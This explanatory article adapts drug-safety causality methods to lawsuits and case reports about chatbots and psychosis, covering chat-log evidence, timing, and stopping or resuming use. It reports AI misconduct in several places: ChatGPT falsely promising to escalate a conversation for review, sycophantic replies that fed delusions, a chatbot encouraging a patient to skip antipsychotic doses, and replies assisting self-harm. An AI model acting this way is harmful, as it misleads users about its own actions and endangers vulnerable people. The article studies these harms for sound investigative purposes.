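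Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 lawsuits pending against OpenAI in June 2026. That month Florida became the first US state to sue the company, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had driven users to suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. All three are in San Francisco, where a jury would probably hear California's definition of a substantial factor. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have reached a verdict on whether a chatbot contributed to a user's death or mental illness.

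## What the person was exposed to, and when

If one of these lawsuits reaches a jury, the jurors will need to know what the chatbot wrote, as will anyone else who grades a case. The exposure is which outputs the person received from the AI system, from which version, how much and when. A drug safety assessor can often find the equivalent facts in a medical chart, which lists the drug, the dose, and the start and stop dates. For an AI system, the record is far longer, and several people and companies may each hold part of it.

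### The records an assessor needs

Unlike a tablet, which contains the same substance for everyone who takes it, a chatbot gives different people different text, even on the same evening. An investigator therefore learns little about a person's exposure from the product's name. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator should ask for after an incident. The paper is about agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, but most of its list also applies to chatbots.

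| Record | Nearest equivalent for a drug | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation, with the time of each message | Dose and dates | The user, in the account history; the company |
| Model and version | Name and batch number | The company; the user may see only the product's name |
| System instructions, which the company or an app's builder places before every conversation | The other ingredients of the tablet | The company or the app's builder |
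| Stored memory from earlier conversations, and the user's own standing instructions | Drug left in the body from earlier doses | The user, in its present state; perhaps the company, in its past states |
| Settings, such as how random the outputs are and whether the system can search the web | How the patient took the drug | Partly the user, partly the company |
| Proof of who was typing | Proof that the patient took the tablets | The user, the household, the company's login records |

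The version matters because a company can change a model without changing its name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the update made it excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Someone who used "GPT-4o" throughout April 2025 therefore talked to systems that behaved quite differently. Drug regulators ask for the batch numbers of vaccines and other biological medicines for a similar reason.

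System instructions can change the outputs just as suddenly. Ezell and colleagues give the example of xAI's chatbot, Grok. In May 2025, a change to its instructions led it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A user who saved only the conversation would have no way to find out why Grok did this.

Reading one conversation alone can be misleading if the system has stored memory. A reply that seems unrelated to the conversation may draw on something the user wrote months earlier. The user can often view the stored memory, but only in its current form, and may have deleted entries since the harm.

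People also share accounts, so a parent's account may contain a child's conversations. Login times, devices, and details in the messages that only one person would know help identify who was typing.

Much of this evidence can be deleted before anyone asks for it. As of August 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered to store nothing for some approved customers unless the law required it. The user's account history may last longer, so an assessor should ask the patient or family to export it immediately.

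A chatbot's assurances about its own records are not reliable evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, read the transcripts of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, which had encouraged Brooks for nearly a month to believe that he had to save the world. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI, it replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) counts this among several false promises ChatGPT made. A user who believed such a message might reasonably stop keeping their own copy of the conversation.

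Clinicians can't be expected to gather everything in the table. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review procedure for AI failures in hospitals and clinics that divides the work. The clinician who notices the problem records the tool, the input, the output, what a safe output would have been and what happened to the patient. An investigator later adds the version, the logs and the origin of the data, if possible. If logs are missing or the version is unknown, the reviewers record that as a limitation and still classify the case. This is sensible for preventing a repeat, but a judgement about causation depends much more on the missing items. The procedure also doesn't cover patients using a chatbot on their own, where the records are usually worse.

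### Why excerpts mislead

Most people who hear about a chatbot case see a few quoted lines. A lawyer, a journalist, a relative or the company may have chosen them, and each has reasons to prefer some lines to others. They also have a huge amount of text to choose from. The transcripts that Adler read run to more than a million words.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that shows how much can depend on which parts of a chat log are selected. The patient, called Ms. A, was 26 and had come to believe that her dead brother, a software engineer, had left a digital version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT once replied, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Anyone who read only that would think the chatbot had led her into psychosis. But it also warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of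 his consciousness was impossible, and a company lawyer could quote those warnings to make the chatbot look careful.

Her own messages are part of the exposure too, because they shaped the replies. She had pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about her brother and told it to use "magical realism energy". Quoting the reply without the request makes it look unprompted. (The request doesn't excuse the reply. A safer system might have noticed that the person asking for magical realism had stopped treating it as fiction.)

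An assessor who cannot read the whole log should choose what to read by a rule fixed in advance. For example, they might read every message from the week before the harm and every tenth conversation before that, then search the rest for the people and ideas that matter to the case. Anyone who quotes a passage should include the messages just before and after it.

### Order, delay and amount

To judge timing on the Naranjo scale or in the WHO-UMC categories, an assessor needs the dates when the exposure and the harm began.

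Both are easy to find when the harm follows from a single piece of advice. If a man asks a chatbot about his blood thinner on Monday and stops taking it on Tuesday, the order is clear, and doctors know roughly how his risk of a stroke changes over the following weeks. Ms. A's case is harder. She first used the chatbot after going 36 hours short of sleep while on call, spent another sleepless night talking to it, and entered a psychiatric hospital several hours after the exchange quoted above. Both the lack of sleep and the chatbot use came before the delusion that put her in hospital.

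Nobody knows what delay to expect between talking to a chatbot and becoming psychotic. For many drugs, assessors can rule out the drug as the cause of a reaction that came too early or too late for the way the drug acts in the body. A chatbot might contribute to psychosis over one night or over a year, so hardly any interval would be evidence that it didn't, and a plausible interval is only weak evidence that it did.

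*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), the largest collection of case reports so far, analysed 185 accounts that people had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, about harm to themselves or to someone close to them. The median length of chatbot use was 12 months in the 64 reports that gave it, and the median length of symptoms was 4 months in the 84 reports that gave it. These may not be the same reports, so the difference between the medians does not show that people typically used a chatbot for eight months before falling ill.

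Even a complete set of answers might not show when the illness started, because many of these illnesses begin gradually. Psychosis often follows months of milder changes such as poor sleep, suspicion and withdrawal from friends. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article that Morrin also led, describes users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, with the risk seldom appearing at a single tipping point.

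Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a 30-year-old software developer who began discussing her unhappy marriage with a chatbot about a year before she saw a psychiatrist. Over several months her use grew from occasional to several hours a day, often late at night, and she saw less of other people. Then the replies began to seem uncannily like what she wished her husband would say, and she started to suspect that he was writing them. Eventually she became certain that he was, and she also believed that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed.

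An assessor could date the onset to her withdrawal, to her first odd suspicion, to the point when she could no longer doubt it, or to the day she reached a doctor. These dates may be many months apart, so recording the earliest and latest defensible ones, and checking whether she started using a chatbot before both, is more honest than choosing one. The delusion about her husband is very unlikely to have begun before she used a chatbot, but the illness as a whole may have, since she was already lonely and under strain when she started.

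Amount of use is the third part of timing, and it is only roughly comparable to a drug dose. The same total number of messages can come from very different patterns of use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The average conversation had about 82 messages, but the median was 14, so a minority of very long conversations must account for much of the total. The assessor should therefore note how long the longest conversations were, what they replaced and what time of day they took place, since several hours of use in the middle of the night mean lost sleep whatever the chatbot writes.

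### When the illness leads to the use

Someone with an undiagnosed brain tumour may take painkillers for the headaches it causes. When a doctor discovers the tumour, the chart will show months of painkillers followed by the diagnosis. Epidemiologists call it protopathic bias when an early symptom of an undiagnosed illness leads to an exposure that then looks like the cause of the illness.

Heavy chatbot use could arise in the same way. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less, talks more and has grand ideas when nobody else is awake, and a chatbot is available at any hour. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and one of the doctors who reported Ms. A's case, compares this to a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom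 of the mania and don't cause it. Sarma also allows that chatbot use may set off psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or may bring the illness on sooner or make it worse in people who were going to fall ill anyway.

Dates can sometimes rule out a claim about what caused an illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed he was receiving coded messages through online media. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic drug. After six weeks he had improved only a little, and by then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His heavy use can't have started an illness that doctors had already diagnosed, but it may still have slowed his recovery.

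More often, the illness worsens and chatbot use increases over the same period. This undermines evidence based on dose, which is valuable for drugs. The Naranjo scale gives a point if the reaction was worse at a higher dose, which makes sense when a doctor sets the dose. But chatbot users decide how much to use it, and if getting worse makes them use it more, the heaviest use will coincide with the worst symptoms even when the chatbot does no harm.

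The records study by Bergson and colleagues has the same ambiguity. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot had reportedly worsened, 17 were in their first episode, compared with 8 of another 28 whose delusions involved AI but whose notes recorded no chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be especially vulnerable. But early psychosis may also lead people to use chatbots, or clinicians may ask more questions when a patient falls ill for the first time.

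An assessor can look for signs of whether the person began to change before their chatbot use increased. Messages to friends, work attendance and bank records may show this. If shopping, phone calls and posting online all rose in the same week as the chatbot use, a developing mania would explain all of them. The opening conversations matter most, because they can show whether the user arrived with a strange idea fully formed or acquired it during, for example, two months of asking about recipes. Evidence that the illness came first doesn't rule out a contribution from the system, because an illness that leads someone to use a chatbot can still get worse as they use it.

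### Evidence that hardly needs timing

Some evidence is so specific that the order of events and the statistics barely matter. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that a single well-documented case can be enough to show that a drug caused a harm, and describe four situations in which this is true:

- The drug itself makes up the damaged or diseased material. Some patients who take triamterene, a drug that makes the body shed water, develop kidney stones composed of triamterene.
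- The place or pattern of the injury gives the cause away, as when a patient holds an aspirin in the mouth and gets an ulcer there.
- A physical or chemical test can prove the effect in that patient. Doctors can apply a drug to the skin under ultraviolet light, with suitable comparisons, to show an allergy that needs both.
- The patient has an infection, and the organism is the same one that was in the product.

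Aronson and Hauben also warn that a drug may be present without having caused the harm. For example, a kidney stone that contains only a trace of triamterene may have formed for other reasons and picked up the drug as it grew. They add that researchers would still need proper studies to find out how often the harm happens.

For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to the matching organism is an unusual instruction or false fact that appears in the transcript and then in what the person did. In 2023, two New York lawyers got in trouble with a judge for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Nobody had to study how often lawyers make citation errors to trace these to ChatGPT, because the decisions existed nowhere else.

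The strength of such a match depends on how likely it would be without the chatbot. Suppose a man with arthritis has to take methotrexate once a week. He overdoses, and an assessor thinks at first that there is a 10 per cent chance that he was following a chatbot's instructions, which is odds of 1 to 9. The rule for updating the odds is

new odds = old odds × P(this mistake, if he followed the chatbot) / P(this mistake, if he did not)

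Say the transcript tells him to take the tablet daily, and he did. Taking methotrexate daily is a well-known mistake that patients make without any help from AI. If half of all such overdoses happen that way, the match only doubles the odds, to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. Now say the transcript contains a strange schedule of every third day except Sundays, and the man copied exactly that onto his calendar. If the chance of his arriving at it in some other way is one in a thousand, the odds become 1,000 to 9, or about 99 per cent. (All of these figures are invented.)

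Even the strange schedule proves only that he followed the chatbot's advice. It doesn't settle the medical question of whether the overdose made him ill, or whether he would have taken the drug correctly without the chatbot, which is a matter of judgement.

The transcript must also show that the chatbot introduced the detail, because chatbots often repeat what users tell them. Moore and colleagues found that 36.3 per cent of the chatbot messages in their logs summarised the user's own statements. If the man had proposed the odd schedule and the chatbot had merely repeated it, the match would not be evidence that he got the schedule from the chatbot, though the chatbot might still bear some responsibility for agreeing. This is the bystander problem again, and only the full log can show who proposed the schedule first.

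### The man who replaced salt with bromide

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and tried to escape. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes how his doctors worked out that he had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago, when many medicines contained bromide.

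As he improved, he told his doctors that he had read about the harms of table salt and decided to cut out chloride, one of its two components. After consulting ChatGPT, he said, he bought sodium bromide on the internet and used it in place of salt for three months. The laboratory measured 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre in his body, against a normal upper limit of 7.3. His psychosis eased over a three-week hospital stay, during which he also received an antipsychotic drug.

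The laboratory result is close to the kind of proof that Aronson and Hauben had in mind. A level more than 200 times the normal limit confirms that he took a great deal of bromide, and together with the typical symptoms it explains his illness. The last link in the chain from output to belief to act to harm is therefore very strong, but a blood test can't show where he got the idea of taking bromide.

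The only evidence of what ChatGPT told him is his own account. The doctors had no access to the conversation, and they say they can never know for certain what it contained. Judging by the dates, they think he used version 3.5 or 4.0. According to the report, he had read that bromide can take the place of chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". It isn't clear whether this qualification was in the chatbot's answer or is the doctors' own guess. If the answer did mention cleaning, he overlooked a strong hint that the substitution had nothing to do with food.

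The doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide. It mentioned that context matters but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This shows that a version he may have used could produce the answer he described, which makes his story more believable. It doesn't show that he received that answer. Their question may have differed from his, they lacked whatever he had typed before it, and he may have used the other version. A single reply also gives no idea of how often the system would have answered in this way. (Replay, which means running a system on the recorded inputs, needs those inputs to begin with.)

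His account is still plausible. Few people would think of bromide as a seasoning, and he had no obvious reason to invent the chatbot's part. But he had studied nutrition at college and had already decided to give up chloride as a personal experiment, so he might have found bromide some other way. With the log, a reviewer could check whether he or ChatGPT raised bromide first, whether he mentioned eating it, and whether the conversation came before the purchase.

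### Delusions about chatbots

Delusions that merely feature a chatbot are much less informative about whether a psychotic patient used one. People have long built delusions out of the technology around them. Moore and colleagues cite a classic 1919 paper on patients who believed that a machine was controlling them, sometimes through invisible wires. A patient who is sure that ChatGPT is watching may have picked up the name from the news. The 28 patients in Bergson's comparison group had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, though some may have used one without mentioning it.

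In terms of the methotrexate example, the match is common whether or not a chatbot contributed, so it barely changes the odds that one did. Even when the patient did use a chatbot, its outputs may have contributed little to the delusion. The software developer couldn't have believed that her husband was writing the replies if there had been no replies, but the case report contains no sign that the chatbot told her he was.

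With a full log, an assessor can identify who introduced each part of a delusion. Ms. A brought up the hope of reaching her brother, and ChatGPT then wrote of "digital resurrection tools" and produced a long list of traces he had left online. Pierre and colleagues read her logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped her delusions to form and was not just their subject. This is a reasonable reading, but the chatbot was adding to an idea she had brought, and she was already short of sleep.

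### How often the record is too thin

Medical devices should have the best records, because manufacturers must report serious problems to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108, about a quarter, might be related to the AI. Another 148, about a third, contained too little information to tell.

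*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports to the FDA and counted the fields left blank.

| Missing item | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |
| Location of the event | 100% | 90.1% |

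Without a date, an assessor can't check that the device came before the harm. But the gap between the two columns may have little to do with AI. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports, so the reporting habits of two companies could explain much of the gap. A filled-in box can also contain wrong information. In the only two reports classed as deaths, the person who contacted the company had indicated that the device was not to blame.

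Reports about chatbots give even less detail. Only 86 of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed gave the month when the harm began. The support group's form for relatives had only a blank space after the question "When did this happen?", which is a poor way to date an illness that took months to develop. Clinicians may not learn much more in person. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how patients use chatbots, notes that some patients mention the chatbot but don't say what they told it.

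### What chat-log studies have found

By late 2026 a few researchers had obtained chat logs. Moore's study, the most detailed, covers 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose relatives reported it. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, drew up 28 labels for what users and chatbots wrote, and had an AI model apply them to every message. The model's labels matched the majority judgement of human raters on 78 per cent of a test sample.

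Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages, and the chatbot presented itself as having feelings or consciousness in 21.2 per cent of its own. More than 70 per cent of chatbot messages had at least one mark of sycophancy, meaning a tendency to flatter and agree, but one of those marks was summarising what the user had just written, which good listeners also do. After the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 per cent.

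These figures show what people in such episodes can be exposed to, but they can't show that the exposure made anyone ill, because Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. The order of events is uncertain even within the logs. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest, but the researchers accept that such messages could result from deep involvement as well as cause it. For nine of the 19 people, they could not identify which model had written the replies.

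Chat logs could help most with timing, if someone can compare them with a medical history. The UCSF doctors who treated Ms. A have announced a study with Stanford University that would compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records. An assessor with both could check whether the first symptoms in the medical notes came before or after the nights of heavy use.

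## Whether the harm eased when use stopped and returned when it resumed

Dates can show that someone used a chatbot before falling ill, but many other things also happened before the illness. Drug safety assessors can often learn more from whether the harm eased after the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) and returned after the patient took it again (rechallenge).

Hammad and colleagues count the return of a harm when a patient takes the drug again among the strongest evidence in drug safety, provided doctors have confirmed the diagnosis. They give less weight to improvement after the patient stops taking it, because many illnesses come and go on their own. The Naranjo scale also gives more weight to a return (2 points) than to an improvement (1 point).

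Some invented figures show why the difference is so large. Suppose half of all similar rashes clear within a week whether or not the patient stops the drug, while a rash caused by the drug always clears within a week of stopping. Seeing the rash clear in that time only doubles the odds that the drug caused it. Now suppose the patient takes the drug again, and a rash caused by the drug has a 1 in 2 chance of returning the next day, while an unrelated rash has a 1 in 200 chance. Seeing the rash return that day multiplies the odds by 100.

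Assessors seldom know both whether the harm eased when use stopped and whether it returned when use resumed. In *Suspected cutaneous adverse drug reactions reported with traditional medicines*, the reaction eased after stopping in 52.1 per cent of reports and came back after restarting in 0.3 per cent. Many patients who restart a suspected drug do so by accident. *Correlation versus Causation?*, a study of 226 cases of suspected liver damage from the painkiller flupirtine, found 15 in which the patient had taken the drug again, mostly without medical supervision. The problem returned or got worse in 13 of the 14 cases with a known outcome. That share may be too high, because patients who restart a drug without trouble have little reason to report it.

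### What the test assumes

Stopping and restarting is a fair test only if the harm can reverse, the effects of the exposure wear off within a known time, and nothing else that affects the harm changes meanwhile. Doctors check such conditions before running an n-of-1 trial, which switches one patient back and forth between a treatment and a placebo. The protocol *Do pilocarpine drops help dry mouth in palliative care patients* requires a drug that leaves the body quickly and stops affecting the symptom once it has gone.

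The rechallenge in *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* was unusually careful but still inadequate. The patient was a 54-year-old man with no psychiatric history. His doctors tracked his mood with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where higher scores mean worse depression.

| Week | Daily semaglutide | Depression score | Other treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
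| 0 | Starts 3 mg | 3 | |
| 4 | Rises to 7 mg | 5 | |
| 6 | 7 mg | 18 | |
| 8 | 7 mg | 16 | Two antidepressants begin |
| 12 | 7 mg | 6 | Antidepressants continue |
| 16 | Stops | 5 | Antidepressants continue |
| 18 | Restarts at 3 mg | 5 | Antidepressants continue |
| 21 | 3 mg | 12 | Antidepressants continue |
| 22 | Rises to 7 mg | 12 | Antidepressants continue |
| 24 | Stops for good | 17 | Antidepressants continue |
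| 28 | None | 4 | Antidepressants continue |

The doctors learned little when he stopped semaglutide in week 16, because he had already recovered on the full dose. He restarted before the drug had cleared from his body, so they had no semaglutide-free period to compare with the relapse and couldn't attribute the relapse to the increase to 7 mg alone.

Other problems may matter more than the leftover drug. By week 21, five weeks after he first stopped, only about 3 per cent of the old drug remained. A simple half-life calculation puts the total, including what had built up from the new doses, at roughly the level he had reached after his first month on 3 mg. His score was 5 then and 12 this time, so the relapse seems to have begun at a drug level he had once tolerated. He also knew what he was taking and that his depression might return, which can affect how a person answers a mood questionnaire.

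The final stop is better evidence, because his score fell from 17 to 4 with no change in his antidepressants. The doctors gave the case 7 points on the Naranjo scale. Without the 2 points for the rechallenge, it would have 5, which still counts as "probable".

### Beliefs have no half-life

The doctors in that case knew how long semaglutide takes to leave the body, but nobody has a comparable figure for how long the effects of a conversation last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with AI models that were trying to change their opinions. Those who talked to GPT-4o retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the change a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that an average shift of 12.9 points straight after the conversation had shrunk to 1.9 points at a follow-up, typically 10 months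 later.

The two studies suggest that part of the effect fades quickly and the rest very slowly. If the effect wore off like a drug, losing the same share every month, 40 per cent remaining after one month would leave about 0.01 per cent after ten. The later study found about 14 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different conversations.

These were also short conversations with people who had little reason to cling to what they had heard. A delusion may last much longer because the person can find new support for it without the chatbot. A man who has come to believe that he is under surveillance will go on seeing parked cars as evidence after he deletes the app. If he is no better a month later, that is very weak evidence of whether the chatbot contributed.

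Some effects should wear off sooner than others. If a chatbot did harm mainly by keeping someone up at night, a week of proper sleep ought to help. An assessor therefore needs to say how the system is thought to have caused the harm before deciding how soon it should ease.

Other harms can't ease when use stops. Someone who gave away their savings during a delusion won't get the money back by no longer using the AI system, and if the person has died, neither test is possible.

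Deliberate rechallenge is unacceptable when the suspected harm is psychological. Even for drugs, the flupirtine researchers would allow it only if the patient needs the drug for a serious disease and no alternative exists. The semaglutide patient had agreed in writing to the risk, and his blood sugar had risen without the drug, but his doctors later accepted that they could probably have avoided the rechallenge by switching him to another diabetes drug. A patient is unlikely to need one particular chatbot that badly, and the risks include suicide. Investigators can instead test the system by running it again on the recorded conversation.

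### Stopping rarely happens alone

People who become seriously ill while using a chatbot usually stop because someone has stepped in, and that person rarely changes only the chatbot use. According to Hammad and colleagues, nobody can accurately judge the effect of stopping a drug (the "dechallenge") if the patient also received treatment for the reaction. By that standard, hardly any psychiatric case involving a chatbot has a dechallenge that can be interpreted.

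The man in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, and slept about five hours in six nights. His family restricted his laptop, and the hospital wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. The hospital also gave him an antipsychotic and sleeping tablets, and he was no longer taking psychedelics. He improved over two weeks. During a later stay at another hospital, he refused the antipsychotic and kept improving, so that drug can't explain the last part of his recovery, but time, group therapy, staying off psychedelics or using chatbots less could.

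The 19-year-old's treatment was failing while he spent his evenings with a chatbot. His case is more interesting because his doctors had a specific idea of what the chatbot was doing. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that he called it "Noah" and thought only it understood him. When he worried about his antipsychotic tablets, it agreed that all chemicals were poisons and encouraged him to skip doses.

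His doctors replaced the tablets with a long-acting injection. Over four weekly sessions, they taught him how chatbots work and why they tend to agree with users. He and the team also agreed that he would delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only for brief supervised tasks and rely more on an in-person support group. Over about three months, he became less convinced of his delusions, used the chatbot less, spent more time with other people and said that the chatbot had misled him about his medicine.

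This fits the doctors' theory, but the injection could account for most of the improvement. If Noah did its harm by persuading him to skip tablets, an injection would prevent that harm even if he went on talking to Noah every night. His recovery is therefore good evidence that missed doses had been a problem, and much weaker evidence about why he missed them. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas themselves mention other possible reasons, such as not recognising that he was ill. (The doctors were right to change everything at once, since their job was to get him well.)

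### Ms. A's second episode

Ms. A's case probably comes closest to an accidental rechallenge with a chatbot, since she recovered, went back to ChatGPT and became psychotic again. But much else had also changed, according to the history Pierre and colleagues give.

She worked in medicine and had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been manic or psychotic. She arrived at hospital agitated and talking fast, convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother, who had died three years earlier. Her doctors paused the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotic drugs in turn. On the third, cariprazine, with a sedative at night as needed, her delusions disappeared. She went home after seven days.

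Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She resumed using ChatGPT, named it Alfred, told it to act as a therapist and talked to it at length about a man she liked. Her account had switched automatically from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she slept little because of air travel and again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She went back into hospital, took cariprazine again and left after three days, planning to use ChatGPT only for work.

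| | Before the first episode | During recovery | Before the second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, through the night | Use in hospital not recorded | GPT-5, long conversations |
| Sleep | 36 hours short, then another sleepless night | Sedative when needed | Short, because of air travel |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Paused | Taking it again |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Tapered | Taking it again |
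| Antipsychotic | None | Cariprazine | Stopped |

If the hospital stay interrupted her chatbot use, the top row looks like a positive dechallenge followed by a positive rechallenge, but the other rows change at the same times. An assessor who gave the chatbot 2 points because the psychosis returned would have to give the stimulant 2 points too. She had also moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which is more like trying a related drug than repeating the original one.

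Pierre and colleagues note that the second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which they say supports the possibility that chatbots' role is "more coincidental than causal". If sleep loss, a stimulant and the lack of an antipsychotic were enough to make her psychotic in the second episode, they may also have been enough in the first, when all three factors were present too.

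The remark doesn't rule out that the chatbot contributed to the first episode, though. Her belief about her brother formed during a night when ChatGPT wrote about resurrecting him digitally, and the same belief came back three months later. The conversations with GPT-4o may have left her with an idea that returned when she was next short of sleep, regardless of what GPT-5 wrote. It is also unclear how closely anyone checked what GPT-5 wrote, since the chat log review that Pierre and colleagues describe covers the period before her first admission.

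The second episode shows that she could become psychotic again within months, even when using a model she found harder to manipulate. To separate the chatbot's effect from those of the other possible causes, an assessor would need a period when they didn't occur together, such as a run of sleepless nights without long conversations, or months of heavy chatbot use while she slept well and took no stimulant.

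### When the system goes away by accident

Withdrawal is better evidence when neither the patient nor anyone caring for them chose the date. Improvement after a parent confiscates a child's phone is therefore weaker evidence, because parents tend to take a phone away when a child is at their worst, and people at their worst often improve somewhat anyway. The parent is probably also watching the child more closely afterward, which could also explain an improvement.

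Outages affect healthy and ill users alike, but most are too short for an assessor to learn much about a delusion. The working paper *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* treats the worldwide ChatGPT outage of December 2024 as a natural experiment. It uses Reddit discussions to study how much people relied on the tool, not illness.

Bans can last longer. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the government objected on privacy grounds. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France or Portugal when the ban began and when it ended. Researchers could apply the same design to psychiatric admissions, but ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so few Italians could have used it heavily for long.

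Companies also change or retire models. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, temporarily restored it for paying users after protests, and announced that developers' access would end in February 2026. Some people therefore lost the model and got it back on dates they had not chosen. But they could use GPT-5 in the meantime, and those who returned to GPT-4o were probably the ones who had missed it most.

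Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, collected 30 cases in which a company shut down, restricted or altered an AI that people used for companionship. They could analyse 19 of them, using about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used three unrelated Reddit communities to account for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1 per cent when the change took effect. The odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5 per cent, but the uncertainty range for that estimate included no change.

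That is evidence of distress at losing a companion, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone got better, because a person who recovers from an obsession with a chatbot may well stop posting about it. Do and colleagues measured communities, not individual patients. They mostly chose changes that users had publicly complained about, and they didn't separately examine what happened when a company reversed a change.

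If someone gets worse after they stop using a chatbot, that isn't evidence that it was harmless. Stopping a drug can itself make people ill, and *Reporting patterns of adverse drug withdrawal events using individual case safety reports* found that 15.9 per cent of reports of these events to the FDA involved a stay in hospital. Someone who feels dreadful without a chatbot and better when they use it again may have become dependent on it.

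The most careful recent study of withdrawal is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14 days. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but the researchers had to rely on participants' own reports about using other assistants on their phones. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, but the effect was small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. General wellbeing did not change significantly.

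Loneliness was still lower in that group two weeks after people could use AI again, which a drug safety assessor might call a negative rechallenge. But even in this well-run experiment, resuming access did not restore the earlier conditions. Participants had seen more of other people during the break, and some of that contact may have continued. They also reported using AI less than the comparison group did.

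No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used an accidental withdrawal to find out whether a psychiatric harm eased. Such a study would need patients whose symptoms someone was already measuring about once a week, and a comparison group whose chatbot stayed the same. It would also need records of whether each patient stopped, switched to another system or regained access to the old one, and of any change in sleep or treatment. It would have to keep participants enrolled, too. In Zhao's study, 20 per cent had dropped out by the end of the 14 days, even though participants were paid. A psychiatric service that recorded which chatbots its patients used could start such a study the next time a company retired a model.

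### Reading the result

Before looking at what happened when use stopped or resumed, an assessor should write down how the system might have caused the harm and how soon, given that explanation, the harm should ease or return. Otherwise almost any delay can seem to fit. The following rule is an unvalidated example.

| Result | When to use it | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The harm eased or returned within the expected time, and nothing else important changed | Easing is modest support for a contribution; a return is strong support if the person resumed the same version in a similar way |
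| Negative | The harm continued after the person stopped, or stayed away after they resumed | Continuing says almost nothing about a belief; staying away is weak evidence against a contribution, and only if the renewed use was similar and long enough |
| Confounded | Treatment, sleep, other drugs or the version of the system changed at about the same time | Score as "not known" and list what changed |
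| Not possible | The person died, the harm cannot reverse, or they never stopped or never resumed | Score as "not applicable", which neither raises nor lowers the grade |

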